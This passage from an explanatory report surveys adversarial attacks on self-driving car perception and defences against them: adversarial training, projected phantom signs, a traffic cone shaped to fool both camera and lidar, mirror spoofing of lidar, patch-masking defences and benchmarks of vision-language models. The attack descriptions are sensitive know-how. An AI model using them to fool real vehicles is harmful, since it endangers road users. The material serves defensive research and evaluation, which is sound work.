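That last figure only illustrates how slow the improvement is. When the researchers fitted one line to models trained on images collected automatically from the web and another to the remaining models, the lines reached zero at 7.7 × 10¹⁵ and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ images. The three estimates span a factor of more than a thousand, and the trend may not stay straight so far beyond the data.

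The line also mixes the effects of data and model size, because developers tend to train larger models on more images. In a second fit that separated the two, ten times as many images lowered the attack success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would then lower the rate by about 2 points, compared with 13 on the simple line.

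Comparing two similar models suggests that the second fit may understate the value of data. The study included two versions of CLIP with the same architecture and the same approach to selecting images. The version trained on 400 million images had an average attack success rate of 27.1 percent, and the version trained on 2.5 billion had a rate of 24.3 percent. For that increase in data, the simple line predicts a drop of 2.5 points and the second fit predicts a drop of 0.4. The actual drop was 2.8 points, much closer to the simple line, but this is only one pair of models.

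Model size also matters. The four DINOv2 models all used the same 142 million images, but the first family of overlays fooled the smallest one 60 percent of the time and the largest 13 percent.

Extra data helped most with artistic versions of objects, and much less with noise, blur and weather effects. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections contain many paintings and sketches but few images degraded in those ways. If so, a large collection helps mainly with the kinds of changes it includes.

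### Better-chosen images

DINOv2 was trained on 142 million carefully selected images. Two SigLIP models, trained on about 155 times as many images from the web, did almost as well as the largest DINOv2 model. For datasets of the same size, the fitted lines put models trained on web images about 7 points higher than the others. These comparisons favour careful selection, but the models also differ in architecture and training method.

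Filtering training data can also remove useful examples. Another version of CLIP, with the same architecture as the previous two, was trained on 2 billion images that had passed a quality filter. It resisted colour changes better than either of them, but under the heaviest overlay in the first family, attacks on it succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the version trained on only 400 million images. Zimmerli and colleagues think the filter may have excluded photographs of partly hidden objects. A carmaker could make the same mistake by discarding blurred or obstructed views as poor data.

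Retraining the ResNet-50 on one overlay also protected it against overlays with more sides, different spacing and a different rotation, but much less against new colours. Training on two colour schemes helped, and a version also trained on varied shapes did best when both shape and colours were new. The network had learned to ignore a certain family of patterns without learning that, in general, something lying over an object doesn't change what the object is.

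Without any such training, six people who labelled photographs under the same overlay, with no time limit, were right 93 percent of the time at the highest opacity. The retrained ResNet-50 and a mid-sized DINOv2 each scored 87 percent. The six-point gap is uncertain because each person saw only 25 photographs at that opacity and the group made ten mistakes in all. The other networks tested scored 26 to 69 percent.

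### Training against the worst change

The overlays in that experiment were fixed in advance. In standard adversarial training, a program computes a new attack on the network at every step, so the attacks change as the network improves. The aim is to find the weights θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ highest value of loss(f(x + δ; θ), y) over all allowed δ ]

Here f is the network, x is a training image, y is its correct label and δ is a change to the image. The inner part looks for the most damaging change within a limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights to make that damage as small as possible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a limit of 8/255, or eight brightness steps for each pixel value. One training step works as follows:

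1. The program takes a batch of images with their correct labels and adds a faint random change to each.
2. It holds the weights fixed and calculates, for every pixel value, whether increasing it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves the value two brightness steps in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than eight steps from the original, the program moves it back to the limit. It carries out the second and third steps ten times.
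4. It then holds the altered images fixed and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss, using the correct labels.

This makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. It also makes relying on faint patterns less useful, because the program reverses those patterns during training and the network is penalised for following them.

Researchers measure the result as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack within the limit. They usually use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where these four fail.

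### A predicted ceiling at 90 percent

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 73.71 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the standard set of small photographs, about 3 points above the previous best. Most of their training images came from image generators. Another of their networks, trained only on generated images, reached 71.7 percent, which also beat the old record. This supports using simulators to make training data, at least for simple pictures.

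The researchers also trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data to estimate how far this approach could go. For training images of perfect quality, they modelled the loss as

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E

N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponded to a robust accuracy of about 90 percent, so the formula predicts that no amount of data or computing would raise it further.

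They estimated that even reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. That is up to a billion times the computing used for their record network. They made this estimate by extending the fitted curve far beyond any network they trained, and better training methods could reduce the computing needed.

The ceiling was partly a problem with the test. AutoAttack made the record network mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then tried to label the altered versions. The three people averaged about 64 percent correct, much lower than on the unaltered versions. The team classed 727 of the altered images as invalid, because too few of the four gave the correct label or the people who did were unsure. On 39 percent of these, most of the people made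 the same mistake as the network.

If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, they would average 90.46 percent over the whole test, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people to 96.5 percent. So some of the network's apparent failures were on images that no longer clearly showed the original object, but most of the gap remained. The human figures are rough because they come from three of the researchers, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people.

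### Records in 2025 and 2026

The best result on CIFAR-10 has improved little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28 percent, 1.6 points above the 2024 record, and no model in that list was newer than 2024. The gain came from a method applied after training rather than from more data. The method, *MeanSparse* (2024), suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals.

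On ImageNet, where the usual limit is four brightness steps per pixel, the best score on the leaderboard was 62.12 percent. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists 71.0 percent for a vision transformer with about a billion weights. Unlike the CIFAR-10 record, this result suggests that larger models can still substantially improve scores on detailed photographs. But the same model's score falls to 46.7 percent when the limit applies to the total change across the image, which lets an attacker change a few pixels a lot.

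Training a network to resist some small-looking changes doesn't guarantee that it will resist others. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), researchers attacked CIFAR-10 networks by altering no more than 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Developers had adversarially trained one of these networks against changes spread more widely over the image, yet several of the attacks left it with an accuracy below 14 percent. This weakness matters for stickers, which also change a small area drastically.

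Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at labelling unaltered images. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture. On ImageNet, the adversarially trained models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images, and their average robust accuracy was 46.7 percent. Suppose an ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong, which is close to what happens when the attacker knows its weights. Then adversarial training reduces the total number of errors only if

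share of images attacked × 46.7 > share not attacked × 8.5

or when attackers alter more than about 15 percent of all images. No road comes close to that. A carmaker might still want the protection, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous moment, but it would pay for it with more errors in ordinary driving.

### Robust networks still see different categories

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robustness makes a network categorise images more as people do. They took four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that two of them confidently placed in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories for the resulting 1,008 pictures.

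On pictures designed to make two of the four classifiers disagree, each classifier agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be one half, because people had to pick one of the two classifiers' answers, so exactly one classifier matched each choice. The result still shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the rest. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85 percent of the time, so the result also shows that robust networks can be confidently wrong about pictures that people read consistently.

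A fairer comparison tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. The classifiers did better than chance, so they share something with human vision, but a 14-point gap is large for networks trained specifically to resist misleading changes. The pictures were artificial and often looked odd, so these percentages don't measure how often the networks would misread a real street.

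Large amounts of ordinary data leave a similar gap. Salvatore and colleagues searched for images that CLIP would match to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" about twice as strongly as it usually matches real photographs. The images they found looked like noise, and they found them just as easily for a caption of random letters. CLIP had learned what bedrooms look like from a vast number of captioned pictures, but those pictures did little to train it to reject noise that no one would photograph and caption.

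### Adversarial training for driving

Chen and colleagues tried adversarial training on two driving tasks. The first was estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead with Supercombo, the network in OpenPilot. For vehicles within 20 metres, retraining on a mixture of four attacks cut the average error under the strongest attack from 34 metres to 6 metres.

However, retraining made the network worse at judging long distances in noisy images. When the researchers added random noise to images of vehicles 60 to 80 metres away, the network placed them about 43 metres too close on average. Before retraining, the same noise had caused an average error of only 0.14 metres. A car that makes this mistake might brake for no reason, so retraining it to resist a rare attack could make it less safe in ordinary bad conditions.

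The second task was detecting stop signs. The researchers retrained one detector only on signs altered with the method that Eykholt's group had used for its stickers, then tested it against Goodfellow's quick method of computing faint changes. Its mean average precision was 41, compared with 73 for the detector with no defence, so training on one attack had made another more effective. The detector may have overfitted because the retraining used only 416 images, and a larger, more varied set might have avoided the problem. The detector trained on the mixture scored 89 against the same faint changes.

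These tests probably overstate how well the defence works, because Chen and colleagues appear to have computed the altered images before retraining the network. A real attacker could compute new ones for the retrained network.

### Accidental changes and chosen ones

Dirt, snow and fallen branches appear with some frequency, whatever the car's weaknesses are. An attacker looks for a change that the training missed. Suppose that changes of kind *i* make up a share *pᵢ* of all those a car meets by accident, and that each causes an error with probability *eᵢ*. Then

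error rate for accidental changes = sum of *pᵢ* × *eᵢ*

error rate for a chosen change = highest *eᵢ* among the changes the attacker can find and make

A network might face 1,000 equally common kinds of physical change and err 1 percent of the time on 999 of them and 90 percent of the time on the last. Its error rate for accidental changes would be about 1.1 percent, but an attacker who discovered the last kind would succeed 90 percent of the time. If more data removed all errors on 500 of the other kinds, the accidental error rate would fall to about 0.6 percent, but the attacker's success rate would still be 90 percent.

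Ordinary training reduces a model's average error, so it suits accidental changes. Adversarial training reduces the model's worst-case error, which suits changes an attacker chooses, but only within the limit its designers set. If that limit is eight brightness steps per pixel, an attacker can exceed it by sticking tape on an object.

Zimmerli and colleagues found that the average and the maximum can be far apart, even for alterations made without using the models' weights.

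| Model | Average attack success rate | Rate for the worst single alteration |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest version | 10.3% | 26.6% |
| Swin v2, large version | 16.8% | 47.2% |
| CLIP, version trained on two combined collections | 18.5% | 69.8% |
| CLIP, version trained on filtered images | 24.0% | 87.7% |

The same alteration also tended to be the worst for all the models in a family. An attacker who knows only which family a system uses could therefore guess which change to try. Tests on four commercial cars showed that finding the weak spot can still be hard in practice.

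A change that people make deliberately can also become much more common as soon as they learn that it works. Before activists in San Francisco started stopping driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, this was presumably so rare that even an enormous fleet would have recorded few examples. Developers can add such incidents to the training data afterwards, but they could not have predicted from past driving how often to expect them.

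## Whether extra sensors, memory and consistency checks close the gap

Retraining works best against changes that developers have already collected examples of. Engineers can also leave the network as it is and add other components around it, such as a check on whether a detection fits the scene, a second kind of sensor, a memory of earlier frames, or a prediction of what should come next. Each imitates one part of how a person understands a scene.

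### Images that a car treats as real objects

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested how driver-assistance systems respond to phantoms, their name for flat images that a system treats as real objects. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X towards it at 18 mph, the car braked to 14 mph. In another test, they briefly inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a television, which stood in for a digital billboard. The Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The team has published two figures for how long the sign appeared, 125 and 500 milliseconds. Phantom signs also caused false notifications from the Mobileye 630, another commercial driver-assistance system.

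A detector and a person both find a stop sign in a phantom, so it isn't an adversarial example, but the person also realises that it is only a picture. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which describes projecting false lane lines onto a track, makes a similar distinction between computed noise, which exploits a model's vulnerabilities, and projections, which exploit the task the model is meant to do. A lack of understanding therefore explains phantoms better than it explains stickers.

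The simplest defence is for the car to wait before reacting to what it detects. When the researchers parked the Tesla in front of a screen, it detected every stop sign they showed for longer than 416 milliseconds. Ignoring anything visible for less than two seconds would filter out such flashes, but the car would also react two seconds late to a real hazard. Waiting also gives no protection against a projection that stays on.

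Nassi's group instead built a check called GhostBusters, which examines each detected sign with four small neural networks:

- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network receives the face of the sign, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- The light network receives the sign's brightness.
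- The depth network receives the apparent movement of each part of the picture between frames, which depends on distance when the car is moving.

A fifth network combines the results of the other four. Nassi and colleagues report that the check caught 99.4 percent of phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6 percent. Phantoms fooled seven sign detectors in 81 to 99.7 percent of attempts without the check, and in less than 1 percent on average with it. The check took 1.2 milliseconds per sign.

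The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the check is reliable, because the researchers chose the threshold to produce it. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,700. The test images also came from the same night drives as the training images, with phantoms on only nine surfaces, so the result doesn't show how well the check works in daylight or on a new surface.

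Of the four networks, the context network comes closest to Endsley's second level, comprehension. It learned from street pictures with the centre blanked out, and in some of them the blanked-out part had contained a sign. This taught it what the usual places for signs look like, but not why people put signs there. Its output might wrongly count as evidence against a stop sign that a road worker holds up in the middle of a lane.

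The light network detects projected signs because they give off more light than real ones, so it wouldn't help against printed ones. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes road signs hidden in printed advertisements, which work because commercial systems ignore a sign's colour and surroundings. The other three networks might still catch these, and using several networks also makes an attack harder. In tests with eight white-box attacks, the committee of networks kept much more of its accuracy than any single member. An attacker with a projector can choose the pixels but has little control over how far away the wall behind them is.

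### What a laser scanner adds

A camera has to infer distance from a flat image, but lidar measures it by timing a laser pulse. As Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats*, the speed of light is constant, so the time a pulse takes to return gives the distance:

distance = speed of light × time ÷ 2

A lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, so a pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has hit something 30 metres away. If somebody projects an image of a pedestrian onto the road, the pulses still reflect from the road surface, and the lidar finds nothing standing above it. A picture can also look three-dimensional from one viewpoint. *PHANTOM* (2025) reports that such illusions succeeded every time at a distance of 7 to 8 metres in simulated tests in sunny and cloudy conditions. A lidar would measure the real surface the picture is on.

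Shape doesn't always distinguish a picture of a road sign from a real one, because real signs are flat too. Lidar could show that a printed stop sign is part of a larger board, but the system would still have to work out what that means. Kim and Kaur (2024) explain in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that the scanner treats a missing return as empty space, even if the pulse passed through something transparent or a dark surface absorbed it. Reflective surfaces, rain, fog and snow can also corrupt the measurements. Still, Kim and Kaur report that lidar data is harder to attack than images.

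Combining readings from different sensors is called sensor fusion, and the system needs a rule for doing it when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attack fools the camera 90 percent of the time and, independently, the lidar 10 percent of the time.

| Rule for accepting an object | Attack hides a real object | Attack creates a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports it | 9% | 91% |
| Both sensors report it | 91% | 9% |

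The rule for combining sensors that best protects against missed objects is the worst at rejecting false ones, and vice versa. Remembering road signs has a similar trade-off, because it helps when a sign is hidden but also preserves false signs. The Tesla in the phantom tests had radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which could have detected a projected pedestrian, yet it braked. Nassi and colleagues think this was probably a "better safe than sorry" policy. That policy is reasonable if hitting a person is much worse than braking for nothing, but it means an extra sensor doesn't protect the car from phantoms.

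### A cone that both sensors missed

The figures in the table assume that the sensors fail independently. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that would make the camera and lidar fail together. Stickers barely affect lidar because they change an object's colour but not its shape. Changing the shape affects both sensors, because it moves the points that the laser measures and alters how the object looks to the camera. The researchers computed small changes to the surfaces of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, using full knowledge of the networks in Apollo and Autoware.

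The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the lidar network both missed the object, so that no rule for combining their outputs could recover it. They digitally added each object to 100 recorded street scenes in which the networks had detected the normal version. The networks missed the altered cone and an altered bench in every scene, and an altered toy car in 91 to 97 percent of scenes, depending on which networks were used. Random changes of about the same size hid the cone in only 8 percent of scenes, so the attack depended on the computed shape and not just on the object being misshapen.

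The physical tests were smaller. The researchers printed a full-size cube and recorded it with a lidar on a real car. The lidar network detected the cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain box of the same size. To test both sensors, they built a model road at about one-seventh scale. Both networks detected a normal cone at 19 of 20 positions but missed the altered cone at 18. In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 19 mph hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal one in all 100.

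No real car drove itself towards an altered object, and the software is now old. The tested systems used fixed rules to combine the two networks' outputs, so the result may not apply to a network that learns to combine data from both sensors. About 75 percent of attacks transferred to other pairs of networks, but some of those pairs had a network in common.

Existing defences helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data reduced the attack's success rate to 66 percent without making normal cones harder to detect, and retraining a camera network on altered benches reduced it to 69 percent. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about smoothing can adapt to it. They suggest adding radar or more viewpoints, but changing an object's shape can affect those too.

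Extra sensors mainly improve perception, Endsley's first level. But a car doesn't have to recognise a cone to avoid hitting it. The altered objects still reflected laser pulses, but the network that converts those reflections into a list of objects failed. A simpler rule against driving into anything solid standing in the car's lane might have prevented the collisions, but it would probably also make the car brake for some harmless things, such as a drifting plastic bag.

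A mirror beside the road can make a lidar report an object that isn't there. *MirrorGuard* (2026) uses simple physical rules to remove the laser points of these false objects. In real recordings, the false objects returned only 14 to 17 percent as much light as the background at the same distance, so a defence can identify them by their darkness. In a test that assumed an attacker who knew this and could brighten the false object, MirrorGuard's other physical tests still removed 98.63 percent of the false laser points. A vehicle running Autoware stopped without the defence but didn't stop in any of ten drives with it. A real car as dark as the false object kept all of its laser points as long as it was at least 3 metres from the false object.

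### Covering the patch without finding it

Sensor checks look for evidence that an object is false. Another approach is to make the label independent of any one small part of the picture. A person can usually recognise a dog with a hand held over part of the photograph, and a classifier that can do the same has a way to resist adversarial patches. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, use this to guarantee the correct label for some images, whatever the patch looks like and wherever it is. Their method, double masking, works with any image classifier:

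1. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks, normally 36, so that at least one of them will completely cover a patch anywhere in the image.
2. The program classifies the image 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label, leaves it in place, and adds every mask in the set as a second mask, one at a time. If all of these double-masked images get the same minority label, the program returns it.
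4. If no minority label passes this test, the program returns the majority label.

If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, the program always returns the correct label after an attacker adds a patch. At least one mask in the first round covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the first round can't agree unanimously on a wrong one. If a wrong label is in the minority, the mask that produced it left at least part of the patch visible. One of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test. If a wrong label is in the majority, the correct label is in the minority, and it passes the test because its mask has already covered the patch.

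The masks have to be larger than the patch to leave no gaps between their positions. In each direction,

mask width = patch width + distance between mask positions − 1

A square patch that covers 2 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, the positions are up to 33 pixels apart and each mask is 64 pixels wide. One mask covers about 8 percent of the image, and two can cover 16 percent.

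To measure the guarantee, the researchers counted the test images that the classifier labelled correctly under every pair of masks. They tested a vision transformer on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The model's accuracy without the defence was 84.8 percent.

| Patch the defence assumes | Correct on clean images | Guaranteed correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 1% of the image | 84.1% | 66.4% |
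| One square, 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| One square, 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| Any rectangle, up to 1% (500 images) | 85.4% | 49.8% |
| Two squares, 1% each (500 images) | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The best earlier method guaranteed correct labels for 26 percent of images against a patch covering 2 percent of the image, and it labelled only 54.6 percent of clean images correctly. Double masking lowers accuracy on clean images by about one percentage point, much less than adversarial training usually does. On a simpler dataset with ten categories, double masking guaranteed correct labels for 96.4 percent of images against a patch of the same size.

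These percentages are minimums, since an attacker may also fail on images without a guarantee. But checking the guarantee requires the correct label, which a car on the road doesn't have. The developer knows that about 62 percent of similar images are safe, but not whether the current one is. The guarantee also doesn't hold if the patch is larger than the defender assumed, and the 5 percent stickers common in attack studies are larger than any patch in the table. Defending against two patches requires a mask for every pair of positions, which increases the first round from 36 classifications to more than 600.

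With 36 masks, each image took 672 milliseconds on a graphics card that is now several generations old. A car at 35 mph would travel 10.5 metres in that time. With fewer, larger masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds, but the guarantee covered only 44.3 percent of images. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames or running the classifications in parallel. *PatchCURE* (2023) adapts double masking so that it can also work on a network's intermediate results, as part of an effort to reduce computation.

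*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defences to classifiers that give a picture several labels, which suits street scenes better. It still describes PatchCleanser as the best such defence for single-label classifiers. Neither defence guarantees anything about an object's position, its movement or what the car does next.

Double masking also can't guarantee the label when a mask hides the detail that distinguishes one road sign from another, and faster computers won't change that. A stop sign may remain recognisable with part of it covered because it has a distinctive shape, colour and word. But only one digit distinguishes a speed limit of 35 from one of 85, and if a mask hides that digit, nobody can read the limit from the sign alone. The type of road would give a clue, as it would have for the sign that McAfee taped, but double masking can use that clue only if the classifier's picture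 shows the road.

### Predicting what the camera should record next

A learned world model goes further than a tracker's memory and predicts the next moments of a scene, often for a particular movement of the car. This imitates Endsley's third level, projection. In principle, the system could compare each prediction with what its sensors record and flag any label that makes the two differ.

For example, suppose somebody puts a flat picture of a vehicle on the road, and a detector reports a real vehicle. The picture is 4 metres long and its near edge is 20 metres ahead. The height that it fills in the camera image is proportional to

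1 ÷ distance to the near edge − 1 ÷ distance to the far edge

After the car moves 10 metres closer, the near edge is 10 metres away and the far edge is 14. The picture looks about 3.4 times as tall as it did, whereas the back of a real vehicle would look only twice as tall. A prediction based on the label "vehicle" would be clearly wrong. GhostBusters' depth network uses similar evidence.

The check works only if the prediction depends on the label. A world model that predicts the camera image directly might correctly predict how the flat picture will stretch, so the false label would cause no disagreement. A stickered stop sign is even harder to catch. If the network classifies it as a speed limit sign in every frame, the label stays consistent and the sign grows in the image just as a real speed limit sign would. The system would need to predict which signs belong at a junction as well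 as how they move in the image. It also has to distinguish impossible events from unlikely ones.

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to check instructions instead of labels. The system predicts what would happen if the car strictly obeyed an instruction such as "turn right", then uses the prediction to help decide whether to obey the instruction, override it or proceed cautiously. On a simulated benchmark of 150 routes with unsafe instructions, it had 38 collisions, compared with 60 for the best version of an earlier system. It was also trained on examples labelled with the right response to an instruction, so the improvement can't be attributed to the world model alone.

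The researchers tested separately whether the world model's predictions contained information about danger. They took 5,095 clips that began without a hazard and trained a simple program to identify those in which one later appeared. The program's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen dangerous clip as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. For hazards two seconds ahead, it scored 0.65 using only the first frame, 0.74 using the world model's prediction and 0.79 using what the camera recorded two seconds later. The prediction contained useful information about the future, but far too little to identify every hazard.

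World models can also be misled through their inputs. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked two models that generate driving videos from a detailed road map and boxes marking where objects are. With full access to the models, they made small computed changes to the data derived from the maps and boxes. These changes could add or remove vehicles in the video, or alter the lanes, without much loss of picture quality. In the most successful test, human judges saw the intended change in 55 percent of cases. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, saw it in only 30 percent, so the success rate depends heavily on who judges it.

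Developers use such videos to train and test driving systems. Training on the altered videos made 3D detection about 4 percent worse and planning about 20 percent worse. The researchers measured this against recorded drives, without the system controlling a car. The attack requires access to the model and its digital inputs, so someone couldn't carry it out with a sticker at the roadside.

The attack still matters for using predictions as a check, because a world model that takes its object boxes from the perception system may repeat that system's errors. If a sticker hides a cyclist from the detector, the model receives no box for the cyclist and may predict an empty lane, which would seem to confirm the detector's mistake. As with camera and lidar, the check is useful only to the extent that it fails for different reasons from the system it checks.

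### Defences that need no understanding

Double masking compares labels, lidar times laser pulses and MirrorGuard applies physical tests to reflections. These methods can prevent errors that people cite as evidence that machines don't understand what they see, but none of them needs to represent what a sign is for or what a pedestrian might do. A system can therefore resist a patch or a projection without understanding the scene.

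These defences also suggest that a classifier can fail on an object it is able to recognise. If covering a patch restores the correct label, the classifier could already recognise the object, but the patch outweighed the evidence it needed. In Firestone's terms, this is a failure of performance rather than competence. The remedy in such cases may be a better way of combining the evidence, which is much easier to build than general understanding.

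However, each defence covers only the errors its designers anticipated. Double masking assumes a limit on the size and number of patches, and GhostBusters was trained on projected signs. Engineers can combine many such checks, but their false alarms add up. Ten independent checks that each reject one correct detection in 1,000 would together reject about one in 100.

The checks also mainly test whether an object is real and has the right label. Waymo's cars had both lidar and cameras when they drove between the cones that closed freeway lanes. The cones were real, and confirming this with another sensor would not have shown that the lanes were closed.

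## Whether models that reason about the scene in language resist better

A car that drives between the cones closing a lane lacks some general knowledge about what the cones are for. Vision-language models learn from huge amounts of text as well as images, and the text contains plenty of knowledge like this. Given a picture of the road, such a model may be able to explain that the lane is closed, or that a stop sign in an advertisement doesn't apply to drivers.

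According to *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), developers want these models in cars and drones because nobody can collect training examples of every rare scene, and a model with common sense might handle a scene unlike any in its training data. DriveLM, one of the systems tested in the paper, gives a vision-language model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions about what is present, what may happen next and what the car should do. A vision-language-action model goes further and outputs the driving path.

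Reasoning about the scene in language makes a vehicle harder to mislead only if the model understands scenes well and that understanding still controls how the vehicle moves after someone has changed the scene. Several tests from late 2026 measure how well models understand scenes, but the attack studies mostly used older models.

### How well the best models comprehend a scene

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers,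 and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text questions.

Consistency matters a great deal in a car, which has to interpret its surroundings again and again. If each answer is right 97 percent of the time and the errors are independent, then

chance of *n* correct answers in a row = 0.97ⁿ

The chance that every answer is right is 89 percent for four answers but only 16 percent for sixty, so a car that relied on one such answer every second would probably get a wrong answer within a minute. The risk on ordinary scenes should be lower, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had got wrong, and because errors tend to cluster in particular scenes.

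For *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the researchers kept only questions that three people had answered correctly, then removed those that were easy for models, which left 2,876. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models and solved 65.6 percent within three tries, but only 27.5 percent of the counting questions.

Both tests are mainly about what a picture shows, whereas the benchmark *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026) tests what a scene implies. Its questions include whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and why a person in a video stops running after a bus. Reviewers rejected 85 percent of the proposed questions, including any that a close-up of the picture would have answered. People answered 93.1 percent of the remaining 522 questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra answered 53.6 percent correctly. The model's score fell to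 6.6 percent without the pictures and videos, so it was not simply guessing from the wording.

More reasoning did not reliably improve scores on this benchmark. In one case, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort by one level lowered its score on questions about earlier events by 14 percentage points. Tools for re-examining the pictures helped, but the best combination of model and tools scored only 59.3 percent on a subset of the questions.

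The questions about what will happen next are closest to Endsley's third level, projection. GPT-6 Astra answered 53 percent of them correctly. Across all the models, 42 percent of the failures on these questions came from misjudging which way something was facing. If a model misjudges which way a cyclist is facing, better reasoning about cyclists won't correct its prediction.

GPT-6 Astra did better than people on some of the spatial questions in *FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each question gives a picture and describes a hypothetical movement of one object. The model has to work out, for example, whether the object would end up closer to the camera than another one. On pictures of robots handling things on tables, GPT-6 Astra scored 88 to 90 percent, depending on how much it reasoned, and people scored 77.2 percent. In simulated rooms, people did better, scoring 64.2 percent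 against the model's 55 to 60.

The comparison is only indicative, because the twelve people and the models answered different selections of questions. The robot videos are also public, so the models may have trained on them. People had most trouble with distances in centimetres, and they often answered as if the object had not moved. They answered 84 percent of questions correctly when the movement did not change the answer, but only 68.5 percent when it did.

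### Whether perception or reasoning is the bottleneck

Most of these results suggest that models fail mainly because they misread the picture. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, found that making models larger is likely to leave more errors in reasoning than in perception. They tested 26 open models, with language components of 1 to 72 billion weights, on four existing sets of questions about detailed pictures. They then fitted the results with a formula:

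error rate = *e* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *R*^β

*N* is the number of weights in the language component, and *R* is the number of pieces of visual data it receives from each picture. The other letters are fitted constants. As *N* and *R* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and only *e* remains. The average value of *e* was 0.155 for reasoning questions and 0.073 for perception questions, so the formula predicts about twice as many errors on reasoning questions as on perception questions even if *N* and *R* grow without limit.

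A minority of difficult cases raises these averages. The median *e* was 0.001, the lowest value the fit allowed, for both kinds of question. About a third of the fits for reasoning and a fifth of those for perception gave an *e* of 0.2 or more. The worst combination was reasoning about scenes photographed from above, where *e* was 0.78. The models tested were also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may not have the same limits.

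The studies seem to disagree partly because they measure different things. Kelly and colleagues counted wrong answers, and that count depends on how many questions of each kind a test contains. Suppose a model gets 9 of 90 perception questions and 3 of 10 reasoning questions wrong. Perception accounts for 75 percent of its errors, although its error rate is 10 percent on perception questions and 30 percent on reasoning questions.

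The choice of questions matters too, as does the way researchers classify the errors.

| Study | How the researchers chose the questions | Where the difficulty was |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Easy for people, but some model had failed | 73% of wrong answers were visual |
| Su and colleagues | Answerable from the picture alone, and not already easy for models | Counting was especially hard |
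| Guo and colleagues | The picture implies the answer but doesn't show it | 53% perception, 41% inferring what isn't shown, 5% reasoning |
| Liu and colleagues | Effects of moving one object | Mostly reading the scene, partly imagining the movement |
| Zhao and colleagues | Existing tests with detailed pictures | More errors predicted to remain in reasoning |

Guo and colleagues attribute 41 percent of failures to inference, but this includes cases in which the model missed a decisive visual cue, which made up 21 percent of all failures. Counting those cases as perception errors raises perception's share to 74 percent, almost the same as in *Humanity's First Exam*.

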